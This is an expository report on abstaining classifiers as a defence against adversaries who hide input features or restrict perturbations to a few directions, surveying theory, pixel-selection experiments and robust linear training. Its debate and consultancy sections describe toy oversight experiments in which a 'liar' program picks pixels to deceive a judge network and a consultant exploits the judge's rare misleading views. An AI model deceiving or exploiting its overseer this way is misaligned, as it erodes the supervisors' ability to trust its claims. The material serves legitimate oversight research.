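# Selective prediction and abstention as a defence against feature-restriction attacks on classifiers

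## What the attack is and what it means for a classifier to abstain

Selective prediction lets a classifier answer "don't know" instead of naming a class. Researchers have studied it since the 1950s, mostly to avoid mistakes on inputs that are hard to read. It can also defend against adversaries who cause wrong answers by choosing which parts of an input the classifier receives, or by altering the input along only a few directions. A classifier that must always answer is often bound to fail on some inputs under these attacks.

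### Classifiers, features and partial views

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Schuster (2024), in *Abstaining Machine Learning*, gives the example of a program that labels tumours malignant or benign. It uses measurements, called features, such as the smallest perimeter of a cell nucleus and the proportion of concave points. In training, the program is given the features of many tumours with their correct labels, and searches for a rule that labels as many of them correctly as possible. With two features, the simplest such rule is a straight line across a graph, with malignant on one side and benign on the other. The program then applies the rule to new tumours. The features of an image are usually the brightness values of its pixels, so a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit is a list of 784 numbers.

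A classifier that divides a graph with a line assigns a class to every point on the graph. The rules inside a neural network are far more complicated, but they also assign a class to any list of numbers, including random noise. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) point out in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* that ordinary models make a prediction even when it is likely to be inaccurate. A classifier that must always name a class is a forced classifier.

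When only some of an input's features are visible, the mask is the set S of visible positions, numbered from 1 to d. The values of input x at those positions, written x_S, are the partial view. The number of possible masks grows quickly with the number of features. A census record with 14 features has 3,432 masks that leave exactly seven visible, few enough for a computer to try them all. A 784-pixel image of a digit has 2 to the power 784 masks, which is too many to search.

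### Hiding features and moving the representation

Most research on attacks against classifiers concerns small changes spread over the whole input, such as a faint pattern added to every pixel. Feature-restriction attacks work differently and come in two forms.

In one form of the attack, the adversary hides features. They look at x, know its true class, and choose a set S of features to leave visible, so the classifier receives only x_S. The adversary can't alter the visible values, and there is usually a limit on how many features they may hide. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, argue that classifiers should withstand this attack by comparing it with the more familiar one, in which the adversary makes imperceptible changes to an image. Just as those changes shouldn't alter the classifier's decision, covering part of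 an object shouldn't make the classifier identify it as a different object. Covering all of it should at most lead the classifier to answer "don't know", an option that exists for this case.

In the other form, the adversary moves the input's representation. A neural network passes an image through a series of layers and, just before the decision, represents it as a vector, which is a list of 512 numbers in the experiments in *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020). The space of these vectors is the feature space. A tiny change to the image can move the vector a long way, and the paper takes this to its limit by letting the adversary move the vector any distance, but only within a randomly drawn set of directions. In the simplest case, the adversary can move the vector to any point on a single line through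 it. The adversary knows the network, the input, its true class and the line, but cannot choose the line. The true class stays the same because the change to the image is small.

The limit on directions matters because an adversary who could move the vector anywhere could place it exactly on a training example from another class. Abstaining would then not help unless the classifier also abstained on ordinary inputs. Balcan and colleagues suggest that the model also covers changes in brightness, contrast or rotation angle, which a person may notice but consider irrelevant to what the picture shows.

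This report uses "feature-restriction attack" to cover both forms, though it is not a standard name. Balcan and colleagues write of a "random feature subspace" threat model, while Wäldchen and colleagues describe an adversarial feature selector. The two literatures have developed largely separately. But in both, the adversary has great power within a narrow range, and the option to abstain changes what a classifier can achieve.

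### Selective predictors and the price of an abstention

A selective predictor is a pair (f, r). The classifier f assigns a class to every input, and the rejection rule r determines whether the predictor outputs that class or abstains by outputting "don't know". El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, give nearly the same definition, but their second function gives the probability of answering, whereas r gives the probability of abstaining. A forced classifier is the special case in which r never abstains. In practice, r is often a threshold on a confidence score, such as the probability the network assigns to its top class.

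Two quantities describe how such a pair performs on ordinary data. Coverage is the share of inputs for which it names a class, and selective risk is the error rate among those inputs. Suppose a predictor is given 1,000 tumours to classify, answers on 800 and gets 16 of those wrong. Its coverage is 80 percent and its selective risk is 2 percent. If the underlying classifier would have got 60 of the other 200 wrong, the error rate without abstention would have been 7.6 percent.

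The classical rule for when a classifier should abstain comes from C. K. Chow, whose paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derived it and related the error rate to the abstention rate. In Chow's model, a wrong answer has a penalty of 1, a right answer has none, and an abstention has a fixed penalty c between 0 and 1. The penalty c represents the consequences of abstaining, such as further medical tests or passing a caller on to a human representative, which are examples from *Learning with Rejection*. To minimise the expected penalty, the classifier names the most probable class if its probability exceeds 1 − c and abstains otherwise. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), with two classes and c = 0.2, the classifier answers "positive" when the probability of that class is above 0.8, answers "negative" when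 it is below 0.2, and abstains in between. If c is 0.5 or more, abstaining between two classes never reduces the expected penalty, because the more probable class is wrong at most half the time.

Choosing a value for c can be awkward, for instance when errors cause deaths and abstentions take up staff time. The alternatives are to set a maximum selective risk and maximise coverage, or to set a minimum coverage and minimise selective risk. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that both formulations lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's. The strategy picks the answer with the lowest expected loss, abstains when that loss is above a threshold, and uses a weighted coin toss when the loss equals the threshold.

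All of this assumes that inputs arrive by chance, which is no longer true when an adversary chooses what to hide. Suppose that among digits sharing a certain right half, nine in ten are 3s and one in ten is an 8. With a penalty of 0.2 for abstaining, Chow's rule answers "3" on seeing only that half. If an adversary hides the left half only when the digit is an 8, that answer is always wrong. The nine-in-ten probability holds for digits in general, but not for the ones the adversary chose to cover. A confidence threshold tuned on ordinary data, however carefully, therefore can't guarantee protection against this kind of attack.

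### Robust error and natural abstention rate

The natural measure against an adversary is robust error, which takes the worst case for each input. It is the share of inputs for which the adversary can obtain a wrong class. When the adversary hides features, an input counts as an error if even one permitted mask leads the predictor to name a wrong class, so a census record counts even if 3,431 of its 3,432 masks do no harm. When the adversary moves the representation, an input counts as an error if any point the adversary can reach gets a wrong class, and Balcan and colleagues average the result over the random draw of directions. An abstention does not count as an error in either case.

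Under that last convention, a predictor that always abstains has a robust error of zero but is useless. The second figure to report is therefore the natural abstention rate, the share of unattacked inputs on which the predictor abstains, or 100 percent minus its ordinary coverage. The defence that Balcan and colleagues propose has an adjustable threshold, and they note that setting it to zero makes the robust error as low as it can be but also makes the predictor abstain on every input. A forced classifier never abstains, so its natural abstention rate is zero, but its robust error is whatever the adversary can inflict.

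Other work on abstention under attack also scores clean and adversarial inputs separately, with small differences in what is counted. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) adds mistakes and abstentions on clean inputs together into one "nominal error" and defines a separate adversarial error that counts only mistakes. Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, studies a learner that receives a stream of examples, some of them planted by an adversary, and penalises it for abstaining only on the genuine ones. The adversary may plant any number of examples, so if abstaining on those were penalised too, the adversary could increase the learner's total penalty without limit.

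This differs from Chow's model, where every abstention carries the same penalty. Neither figure measures how often the adversary can force an abstention, so a predictor could have zero robust error and a zero natural abstention rate while abstaining on every attacked input. Whether that counts as a successful defence depends on what happens after the predictor abstains.

### Why a forced classifier fails on a shared view

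Under the hiding form of the attack, some errors are unavoidable without abstention. Suppose an image of a 3 and an image of an 8 have identical right halves. In many people's handwriting they nearly do, since an 8 differs mostly in the strokes on the left that close its two loops. If the adversary hides the left half of whichever image comes up, the classifier receives the same partial view in both cases and must give the same answer. Whatever digit it chooses will be wrong for at least one of the two images.

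The argument makes no assumption about how the classifier works. More training data or a larger network would not help, because the view does not contain the information that separates the two digits. Randomizing the answer does not help on average either. A classifier that answers "3" with probability q on this view is right about the 3 with probability q and right about the 8 with probability at most 1 − q, so it makes at least one error in expectation over the pair. Abstaining avoids these errors. Both digits are completions of the visible half, meaning ways of filling in the hidden pixels that agree with the visible ones, so a predictor that abstains whenever completions of different classes exist gets neither digit wrong.

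The same reasoning gives a bound for a whole dataset. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) derives one for two classes and attacks in general. It uses a "conflict graph", which has a point for each example and a line between two examples of different classes if the adversary can make them look the same. For any two joined examples, the probabilities of a correct answer add up to at most 1. If 100 test digits include ten such pairs with no digit in common, every forced classifier has a robust error of at least 10 percent.

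Suppose there are three equally likely inputs, one from each of three classes, and each pair shares a view but no view is common to all three. A classifier with fixed answers can protect only one of the inputs, because an input is safe only if the classifier names its class on both of the views it shares. The error is therefore at least two thirds. A classifier that tosses a fair coin between the two candidate classes on each view has an error of one half, provided that the adversary cannot see the coin. If a single view is common to all three inputs, randomizing no longer helps. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) shows that always naming the most probable class is then optimal, which brings the error back to two thirds.

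The argument does not apply directly to an adversary who moves the representation. Two lines in random directions through a 512-dimensional space almost never meet, so two inputs will rarely end up at the same point. Balcan and colleagues prove that classifiers that cannot abstain also fail against this adversary, but for a different reason.

### What the argument leaves open

How much damage a shared view does in practice depends on how often classes in the data share one. Wäldchen and colleagues give two examples from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. A small patch of pixels taken from a 4 appeared in 13 images, all of them 4s, and a patch from a 2 appeared in 16 images, all of them 2s. They had trained a selector to find telling patches, so these are favourable cases, but they show that a small view can be enough to determine the class. An adversary instead looks for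 a patch that classes share, such as a piece of plain sea that could come from a picture of a boat or a picture of an island.

It also depends on how much the adversary may hide. Two inputs that agree on a view also agree on every smaller view inside it, so letting the adversary hide more can add conflicts but never remove them. If the adversary may hide everything, all inputs share the empty view, and a classifier that cannot abstain can be right about at most one class.

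Hidden features are sometimes easy to handle for a predictor that may abstain. If ordinary inputs are always complete, and the predictor can distinguish a hidden pixel from a black one, it can answer on complete inputs and abstain on all others. It then never abstains on ordinary inputs, and the adversary gains nothing. The problem is harder when features also go missing without an adversary, when the predictor has to work from a handful of features, or when a deleted value looks just like a real one.

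A forced classifier must be wrong on one of the two inputs, but its designer can choose which. Suppose that a malignant and a benign tumour share a view, and that the adversary only wants to pass malignant tumours off as benign. A forced classifier that answers "malignant" on that view stops this adversary without abstaining, though it also raises false alarms on benign tumours that happen to have the same measurements missing. This defence doesn't work against an adversary who is content with either mistake.

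## Image classifiers shown only a few chosen pixels

The shared-view argument gives a minimum number of errors for a forced classifier. Trained networks can make many more errors than this, and their accuracy depends heavily on how the visible pixels are chosen. In the experiments described here, a program with access to the whole image leaves a small part of it visible and hides the rest. It can't alter the visible pixels, so these are all cases of hidden features. The program is sometimes an adversary, but in some experiments it chooses pixels to help the classifier, or only to make it confident.

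### Searching for the pixels a network relies on

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020), Carter, Jain and colleagues asked how few pixels an image classifier needs to classify an image confidently. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes such as ships, birds and aeroplanes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 in all.

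The researchers' central idea is the sufficient input subset, a minimal set of pixels that is enough on its own to make the network confident. A set S is sufficient for class c when f_c(x_S), the network's probability for that class with only the pixels in S visible, is at least some threshold, which was 0.99 in most of the CIFAR-10 tests. A network trained on whole photographs can't process an image with missing pixels, so they filled each hidden position with the average pixel value over all images, which should give the network as little information as possible.

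They found these subsets by backward selection, starting from the whole image. The program hides each pixel in turn, measures how far the network's confidence in its original answer falls, and puts the pixel back. It then removes the pixel whose absence lowered confidence least, and repeats the process on the remaining pixels until none are left. To build the subset, it starts from a blank image and restores pixels in reverse order of removal until confidence reaches the threshold. Smaller sufficient subsets may exist, because the program never reverses a removal during selection.

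For a CIFAR-10 image, this takes about half a million passes through the network. ImageNet images have 89,401 pixels at the size used here, so the same procedure would need about four billion passes per image. Carter and colleagues therefore used a faster method. A single gradient calculation estimates how hiding each pixel would affect the network's confidence, and the program uses that estimate to choose 100 pixels to hide at a time. The resulting subsets may be larger than those the slow method would give, but they are still sufficient, because the program checks each one against the network.

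### Confident answers on views that people cannot read

On CIFAR-10, three common network designs needed on average between 2.2 and 2.5 percent of an image's pixels, or about 22 to 26 out of 1,024, to reach 99 percent confidence. On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed about 9 percent of the image to reach 90 percent confidence.

Carter and colleagues also kept only 5 percent of each CIFAR-10 image, about 51 pixels, choosing those that backward selection removed last. The networks classified these subsets almost as accurately as the full images and were slightly more confident on them, by between 1.2 and 3.5 percentage points on average.

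People were poor at classifying the same views. Four participants looked at 100 images that the networks had classified correctly with at least 99 percent confidence. With 5 percent of the pixels visible, they named the right class 19.2 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Their accuracy rose to 40 percent with 30 percent of the pixels and to 68 percent with half of them. On complete CIFAR-10 images, people get about 94 percent right.

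In the ImageNet photographs, the chosen pixels often lay outside the object. For a pizza they traced the plate and the table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were pieces of sky. Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for cases where a network assigns a class with high confidence based on parts of an image that mean nothing to a person. A network trained to resist imperceptible changes to its input had the same fault, which suggests that robustness to those changes doesn't carry over to feature-restriction attacks.

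### Do the chosen pixels carry a real signal?

Networks are often overconfident on strange inputs, so the high confidence might have been an accident of how these particular networks respond to nearly blank images. To test this, Carter and colleagues trained new networks from scratch on only the selected 5 percent of pixels in each training image, then tested them on test images reduced the same way. If the selected pixels held no real information about the class, the new networks should have failed on the test images.

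They did not fail. The results for ResNet18, a widely used network with 18 layers, also show how different selected pixels are from random ones:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole images | Whole images | 95.2 |
| Whole images | Selected 5% | 94.8 |
| Whole images | Random 5% | 10.1 |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 95.0 |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 51.3 |

The network trained on whole images does no better than guessing when shown a random 5 percent of the pixels, but loses almost no accuracy when shown a selected 5 percent. Testing it only on random pixels would have made it look useless on sparse images and would not have revealed that it can be highly confident on some of them.

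Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels are valid statistical patterns in the benchmark, which a network can learn because they also hold for new images from the same collection. Some of the signal may instead come from the selection itself, because the program that chose the pixels had access to the whole image and kept those that favoured the network's own answer. The accuracies fit this reading. ResNet20, a smaller network, normally gets 92.5 percent on whole images, but it reached 94.9 percent when trained and tested on pixels that ResNet18 had selected. ResNet18 fell to 92.5 percent on pixels that ResNet20 had selected. In both cases, the new network's accuracy was close to that of the network used to select the pixels.

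A similar caution applies to ImageNet. Inception v3 reached 71.4 percent accuracy when trained and tested on a selected tenth of the pixels, but it also reached 64.5 percent on a random tenth. Even randomly chosen pixels hold a good deal of information for a network trained on them.

The selected pixels were also specific to the network they came from, unless another network had been trained on such pixels. One ResNet18 classified its own 5 percent subsets with 94.8 percent accuracy, while a second ResNet18, trained in the same way from a different random start, classified them with 25.8 percent accuracy. An adversary looking for such subsets would therefore do much better with access to the network under attack than with a substitute. Averaging several networks made the sufficient subsets larger, because the pixels then had to satisfy all of the networks. Hiding a random fifth of the pixels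 during training and testing also made the subsets larger, but it lowered ResNet18's accuracy by about one percentage point. Carter and colleagues regard both measures as partial remedies.

### What a confidence threshold would let through

A selective predictor built on ResNet18 with a confidence threshold of 99 percent would answer on 8,596 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, a coverage of 86 percent. But each of those images also has a sufficient subset, averaging 26 pixels, on which the network passes the same threshold, so the predictor would also answer when shown only those pixels.

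Better-calibrated confidence gives only limited protection. Carter and colleagues rescaled the networks' confidence scores to match their accuracy more closely. At the same 99 percent threshold, the recalibrated ResNet18 would answer on only 5,934 images, while its sufficient subsets grew to just 3.5 percent of the image, or about 36 pixels. For VGG16, recalibration cut the number of images above the threshold from 9,048 to 23, yet the subsets still averaged only about 8 percent of the image. Recalibration therefore reduced coverage on ordinary images much faster than it eliminated the sparse views. Calibration fails on chosen views for the same reason that Chow's rule does.

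These results do not demonstrate an attack, however. The program looked for pixels that supported the answer the network had already given on the whole image, and that answer was usually right. An adversary would run the same search with a wrong class as its target, and Carter and colleagues give no success rate for that. Their results do show that a network can be highly confident on a partial view that contains too little for a sensible judgement, so a confidence threshold may fail to reject a view that someone has chosen.

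A predictor under this attack can't use the size of the sufficient subset instead of confidence to decide when to abstain, because computing the size requires the complete image. The evidence also conflicts on how size relates to error. In the CIFAR-10 tests, images that the networks misclassified had smaller sufficient subsets than images they got right, even though the networks were less confident on the misclassified ones. That would be a reason to distrust answers that rest on very few pixels. But *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) compared newer networks and found that misclassified images had larger sets. Different definitions may partly explain the disagreement. The later work counts a set as sufficient if the network still puts the same class first, even with very low confidence, while Carter and colleagues require the confidence to stay above a threshold.

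### Two selectors with opposite aims

An earlier experiment included one selector that chose pixels to mislead the classifier and another that chose pixels to help it. *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposes that people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do by having two systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. For a first test, the researchers replaced the human with a small network that sees a few pixels of an MNIST digit, and the debaters with two search programs that see the whole image.

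The judge was trained beforehand on random selections of non-black pixels and then kept fixed. It classified 59.4 percent of digits correctly from six random pixels and 48.2 percent from four. In the game, one player argues for the true digit and the other, the liar, argues for a false one. Both declare their digits at the start, then take turns revealing one non-black pixel at a time, up to a total of four or six. The player whose digit gets the higher score from the judge wins, regardless of the other eight digits' scores. Each player chooses its moves by trying out 10,000 continuations against the judge itself. The liar may play the game with each of the nine false digits, and wins if any of them succeeds.

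The honest player won 88.9 percent of the time with six pixels and 85.2 percent with four. That looks like a jump of 30 to 37 points over random pixels, but the two tests are not quite alike. On random pixels the judge chooses among ten digits, and in the game it compares only two. The researchers also ran a version in which the liar declares nothing and wins whenever the judge's top choice among all ten digits is wrong, which makes for a closer comparison:

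| Pixels shown | Random pixels (%) | Debate, liar declares nothing (%) | Debate, liar declares a digit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2 | 59.7 | 85.2 |
| 6 | 59.4 | 74.4 | 88.9 |

The gain in the middle column is 11.5 points with four pixels and 15 points with six. The figures average over who moves first, which matters because the second player can react to every move the first player makes. When the honest player opened the four-pixel game without a declared lie, it won only 51 percent of the time, barely above the judge's accuracy on random pixels. Forcing the liar to commit to one digit made it much weaker, since it could no longer switch to whichever wrong answer best fit the revealed pixels.

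OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a blog post published alongside the paper, gives an example in which the true digit is a 5 and the liar argues for a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which the two digits share. The honest player answers with pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have none, and the judge decides on 5. The post suggests that an image usually contains more pixels that point convincingly to the truth than to a lie, so pixels chosen honestly outweigh an equal number chosen maliciously.

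Most successful lies were claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. The judge was particularly easy to persuade that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. The researchers attributed this to the rule that players could reveal only non-black pixels. An 8 has strokes almost everywhere that a 5 does, plus some more, so the way to show that a digit is not an 8 is to point to a dark pixel where an 8 would be bright. Players could not do this under the rule, so some digits had shared views even though a single dark pixel could have separated them.

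For the attack studied here, the main limitation is that the liar controlled only half of the visible pixels. The paper gives no result for a liar who picks them all, but the random-pixel figures imply a minimum. The six-pixel judge was wrong on 40.6 percent of random views, averaged over the test images. Each image can contribute at most 100 percent to that average, so at least about 40.6 percent of the images must have some view on which the judge fails. An adversary free to choose every pixel would find those views, so the judge's robust error is at least about 40.6 percent. OpenAI says in its post that debate does not attempt to deal with adversarial examples.

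### A consultant and a frozen judge

A later version of the pixel game tested whether the second player was needed by comparing debate with "consultancy", a term from research on supervising AI. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues use the term for a set-up in which a single AI tries to convince a judge who asks questions. In the pixel version, the judge asks no questions. A program called the consultant sees the whole image, names a class, and reveals the part that best supports it.

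The designers divided each image into 36 square cells, of which the judge saw four. That gives 58,905 possible masks, few enough to try them all. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), each in original and "whitened" form. Whitening gives every class the same average image and the same correlations between pixels, so only more complicated patterns distinguish the classes. The judge was again a small network trained on random masks. In the first set of experiments it stayed frozen, meaning it learned nothing from how the consultant chose.

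The frozen judge classified 60.6 percent of MNIST images correctly when a random mask showed it only four cells of each image. Its accuracy rose to 99.2 percent, the same as that of a second classifier that saw the whole image, when a helpful program chose the four cells. For each image, the program picked the mask that made the judge most confident in the second classifier's answer.

At full strength, the consultant picks the class c and mask S that maximise p(c | x_S), the judge's probability for class c on the view x_S. It aims neither to help the judge nor to cause errors, so it names the true class if that class gets the highest score and a false class otherwise. An adversary needs only a mask on which the judge is wrong, however low the score.

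The designers varied how hard the consultant optimises by using quantilizers, which choose at random from the best k options. With k = 1, the consultant searches all 58,905 masks for the highest score. With k at its maximum, it names the class with the highest average score over all masks and shows the judge a randomly chosen mask. The table gives what the designers call selection accuracy, the share of images for which the player naming the class names the right one. This differs from the judge's accuracy, which is shown in the first column.

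| Dataset | Judge, random mask (%) | Weakest consultant (%) | Strongest consultant (%) | Strongest debate, four turns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.6 | 93.5 | 90.4 | 95.3 |
| MNIST, whitened | 58.0 | 94.7 | 72.0 | 93.3 |
| FashionMNIST | 66.7 | 79.4 | 72.6 | 79.6 |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 55.6 | 72.5 | 50.6 | 73.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.3 | 49.1 | 40.9 | 47.8 |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 31.0 | 44.4 | 31.5 | 40.3 |

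Selection accuracy fell in all six cases as the consultant optimised harder, by between 3.1 and 22.8 percentage points. Suppose an image shows a 4, and the judge's average probability over all masks is 0.6 for "4" and 0.2 for "9". A consultant that uses averages picks "4". But among the 58,905 masks there may be one unusual mask for which the judge gives "9" a probability of 0.999, while the best mask for "4" reaches only 0.998. A consultant that uses the single best mask then picks "9". Searching harder makes the consultant's answer depend more on rare masks where the judge is badly wrong because it was trained on random views.

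In the debate version, a second player picked half of the cells to lower the judge's score for the class the first player had named. At full strength, debate kept selection accuracy between 4.8 and 22.9 points above the consultant's. But it hardly improved on the weakest consultant, which averages the judge's scores over every mask. The designers infer that the opponent mainly kept the first player away from the rare misleading masks. A classifier under attack cannot use this averaging, because it requires access to the whole image and the classifier gets only one view, chosen by someone else.

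### Judges that learn from selected views

In the second set of experiments, the judge kept training while the consultant chose masks. At each step, the consultant searched for the class and mask that the current judge scored highest, and the designers then used the resulting view to adjust the judge towards the true class. When a misleading mask worked, this training lowered the judge's score for that kind of view. On MNIST, the retrained judge correctly classified 95.8 percent of the views that the consultant chose for it, from only the four cells. The same kind of network had correctly classified 60.6 percent of random views.

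Part of this gain comes from the consultant's objective, which is to get a high score. Once the judge has learned to give high scores only where they are deserved, the easiest way to get one is usually to show good evidence for the true class. In other runs, the judge was also given the class the consultant had named. It learned mostly to adopt that claim and was still right 94.4 percent of the time, because the consultant had little to gain from false claims that the judge would catch.

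Debate lost its advantage once the judge had been retrained. Without seeing the claims, judges reached 92.3 percent when each player revealed two cells together and 85.2 percent when the players alternated single cells, both below the 95.8 percent for consultancy. Judges did better when they knew which player had revealed each cell. When the designers gave them the same kind of evidence but shuffled the cells to hide this, the two figures fell to 87.0 and 73.7 percent. What a judge can infer from a cell depends on whether the player who revealed it was supporting the claim or attacking it.

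Two cautions apply to the 95.8 percent. First, the consultant in these runs may have missed some misleading masks because, to save time, it compared only 1,296 random masks per image, about 2 percent of the total. The consultant facing the frozen judge had searched all of them. Second, the judge had adapted to a selector designed to get high scores, and the designers did not test it against one designed to cause errors. Wäldchen and colleagues include such an opponent when they train a classifier with a "don't know" output.

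The 2018 researchers had kept their judge fixed because training it together with the players assumes that someone already knows the right answer. That assumption would defeat the purpose of supervising a system that knows more than its judge, but it is less of a problem when defending an ordinary classifier, whose training images are already labelled.

### Forced answers and admissions of ignorance

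None of these classifiers could abstain. The networks that Carter and colleagues tested spread all their probability over the ten or 1,000 classes. The 2018 judge picks the digit with the higher score, even when both scores are low, and the judges in the 36-cell game choose among ten classes. The variant closest to allowing refusal had the judge score only whether the first player's claim was correct. With ten of its 13 judges, selection accuracy ended at about 10 percent, which is chance.

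The experiments therefore measure how pixel selection affects classifiers that must always answer. They don't report a natural abstention rate or a robust error for a predictor that can abstain, so they can't show how many misleading views a "don't know" output would have caught or how many correct answers it would have withheld.

At full strength, the consultant finds the frozen judge's most confident answer across all 58,905 views of an image. That answer was wrong for 9.6 percent of MNIST images and 59.1 percent of CIFAR-10 images. If the judge abstained below a fixed confidence threshold, any threshold low enough to let it answer on even one view of such an image would also let it give the wrong answer on its most confident view. The threshold could prevent this error only by making the judge abstain on every view of the image, so a defence would need different scores or a different rule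 for abstaining.

*AI safety via debate* proposes that the judge reward a player who admits that a question can't be settled, provided that the player successfully defends the admission, though the paper's MNIST game didn't include this option. Its example is a board game that may be too long to resolve in a debate of 100 moves. If one player claims that it is, the two play the game, with one trying to win quickly and the other trying to delay. If the game ends within 100 moves, the claim was false. In the pixel game, a player might claim that six pixels aren't enough to identify the digit, and the opponent would try to refute this by revealing six that are.

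Players must defend a plea of ignorance because debate would be useless if "nobody can know" always won. The researchers expect that people would notice if players pleaded ignorance too often. They are less sure that anyone would notice a player giving an answer when it ought to admit ignorance.

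## Training a classifier to survive the loss of a few features

A forced classifier can sometimes withstand an adversary who removes only a few features, because the remaining features may still be enough to identify the class. The two main ways to build such a classifier are to train a single classifier against the worst deletion the adversary could make, or to have many classifiers vote, each on a different part of the input. The training methods are designed for an adversary who hides features, while most of the voting methods also cover one who overwrites them with false values.

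### The worst deletion for a linear classifier

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, studied classifiers that train on complete data and then lose features when they are used, as when a camera's pixels fail or spammers stop using the words a filter has learned. Their adversary knows the classifier and may delete a different set of up to K features from each input. A deleted feature takes the value zero, so a deleted pixel looks like a black one. The classifier therefore can't abstain whenever a feature is missing.

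They considered linear classifiers, which multiply each feature x_i by a weight w_i, add up the products and a constant b, and choose between two classes by the sign of the total. The true class y is +1 or −1, and the margin is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the answer is right. Feature i contributes y·w_i·x_i to the margin. Because the contributions add up, the adversary does the most damage by deleting the K features with the largest positive contributions. This lowers the margin by the sum of those contributions, s, to y(w·x + b) − s.

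Training uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), which is zero when the margin is at least 1 and grows steadily as the margin falls below that. Under attack, it becomes the worst-case hinge loss:

max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + s)

Suppose an input has five features, all equal to 1, its true class is +1, and b is −7. One classifier has weights 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and another has a weight of 2 on every feature. Both start with a margin of 10 − 7 = 3.

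| Features deleted | Margin, weights 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Loss | Margin, weights 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| K = 1 | −3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| K = 2 | −4 | 5 | −1 | 2 |

The classifier with one large weight fails as soon as the adversary deletes that feature. The one with equal weights survives one deletion but not two. No other weights would help against two deletions if an undamaged input with three features equal to 1 and two equal to 0 belonged to the other class, because the adversary could then make the two inputs look identical to the classifier.

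Training should find weights that keep the worst-case loss low over all the examples. This is difficult because s depends on which features the adversary deletes, and that choice changes with the weights. Globerson and Roweis avoided this problem by replacing s with a minimum. For any number z of at least zero, they add K·z to the total amount by which contributions exceed z. The result is never less than s, and it equals s when z is the K-th largest contribution, if that is positive. With contributions of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1 and K = 2, setting z to 1 gives 2 + 5 = 7, which is the sum of the two largest. The computer can then choose the weights and the values of z together. With a penalty on the squared weights, this is a quadratic programme, which standard software solves efficiently. It is larger than the problem for an ordinary support vector machine, the usual way of training a linear classifier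 to have a wide margin. Globerson and Roweis considered it practical for about 1,000 examples with 1,000 features each.

The experiments tested the method on 12 pairs of MNIST digits that are hard to tell apart, with 50 training images per digit, and deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels from each test image. The method's error rate rose more slowly than that of a support vector machine. On a public collection of spam, the method did better than the support vector machine even with nothing deleted. On a second collection, from one researcher's mailbox, it did better up to about 20 deletions. Beyond that, neither method did better than always predicting the more common class.

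The digit tests deleted pixels at random, which is much milder than the attack the method was designed for, so they do not measure robust error. K = 25 worked best for telling 4s from 7s with 50 pixels missing. The researchers also chose K using held-out images with the same kind of deletion as the test images, but a designer facing a new adversary would have no such images.

### Dekel and Shamir's linear programme

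A penalty on squared weights still allows one very informative feature to receive most of the weight. *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features* (Dekel and Shamir, 2008) instead caps the size of every weight at C, which forces the classifier to draw on many features. It also gives each feature j a value v_j, reflecting how informative the feature is or how much it costs to obtain. The adversary may delete any set of features whose total value is at most N. If every value is 1, this is the same as a budget of K features.

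For every training example i and every set J of features that could survive, they required

y_i(b + Σ w_j·x_ij) ≥ γ·V(J)/P − ξ_i

where the sum runs over the features in J. V(J) is the total value of the surviving features, and P is the least value that can survive. The number γ sets the required margin, and ξ_i is the amount by which example i falls short of it. Training minimises the average shortfall. The required margin is γ when the adversary spends the whole budget and larger when it deletes less.

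This is a linear programme, meaning that the objective and constraints are all linear, but it has far too many constraints. An email with 57 features can lose exactly five of them in 4,187,106 combinations, and each combination needs its own constraint for every training email. Dekel and Shamir used a method similar to Globerson and Roweis's to rewrite the problem as a programme whose size grows only with the number of examples times the number of features. The new programme gives the same solution if every feature is 0 or 1. For other values, its minimum is too high by at most C/γ, provided the inputs are scaled to a length of at most 1.

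In their first test, they generated 1,000 examples with 20 ordinary features, flipped a fifth of the labels, and added two more features that each copied the final label. When they removed one copy from the test data, both their classifier and a support vector machine made no errors. When they removed both, the support vector machine's error rate rose to 47.7 percent, close to guessing, because it had put nearly all its weight on the copies. Their classifier, which had been trained for the loss of both copies, had an error rate of 22 percent, only slightly above the best possible.

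They also tested their classifiers on spam and digits while a program deleted the most valuable features of each input until it reached its deletion limit. The classifiers again made fewer errors than the support vector machine. One was trained with a method that needs less computation. It processes the training examples one at a time, updates capped weights after each harmful deletion, and averages the results.

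In *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, a longer version of the work, Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009) compared their classifiers with an improved version of Globerson and Roweis's method. Their classifiers did clearly better on two collections of digits, where neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information. On spam and tumour measurements, which have less redundancy, the methods performed about equally well.

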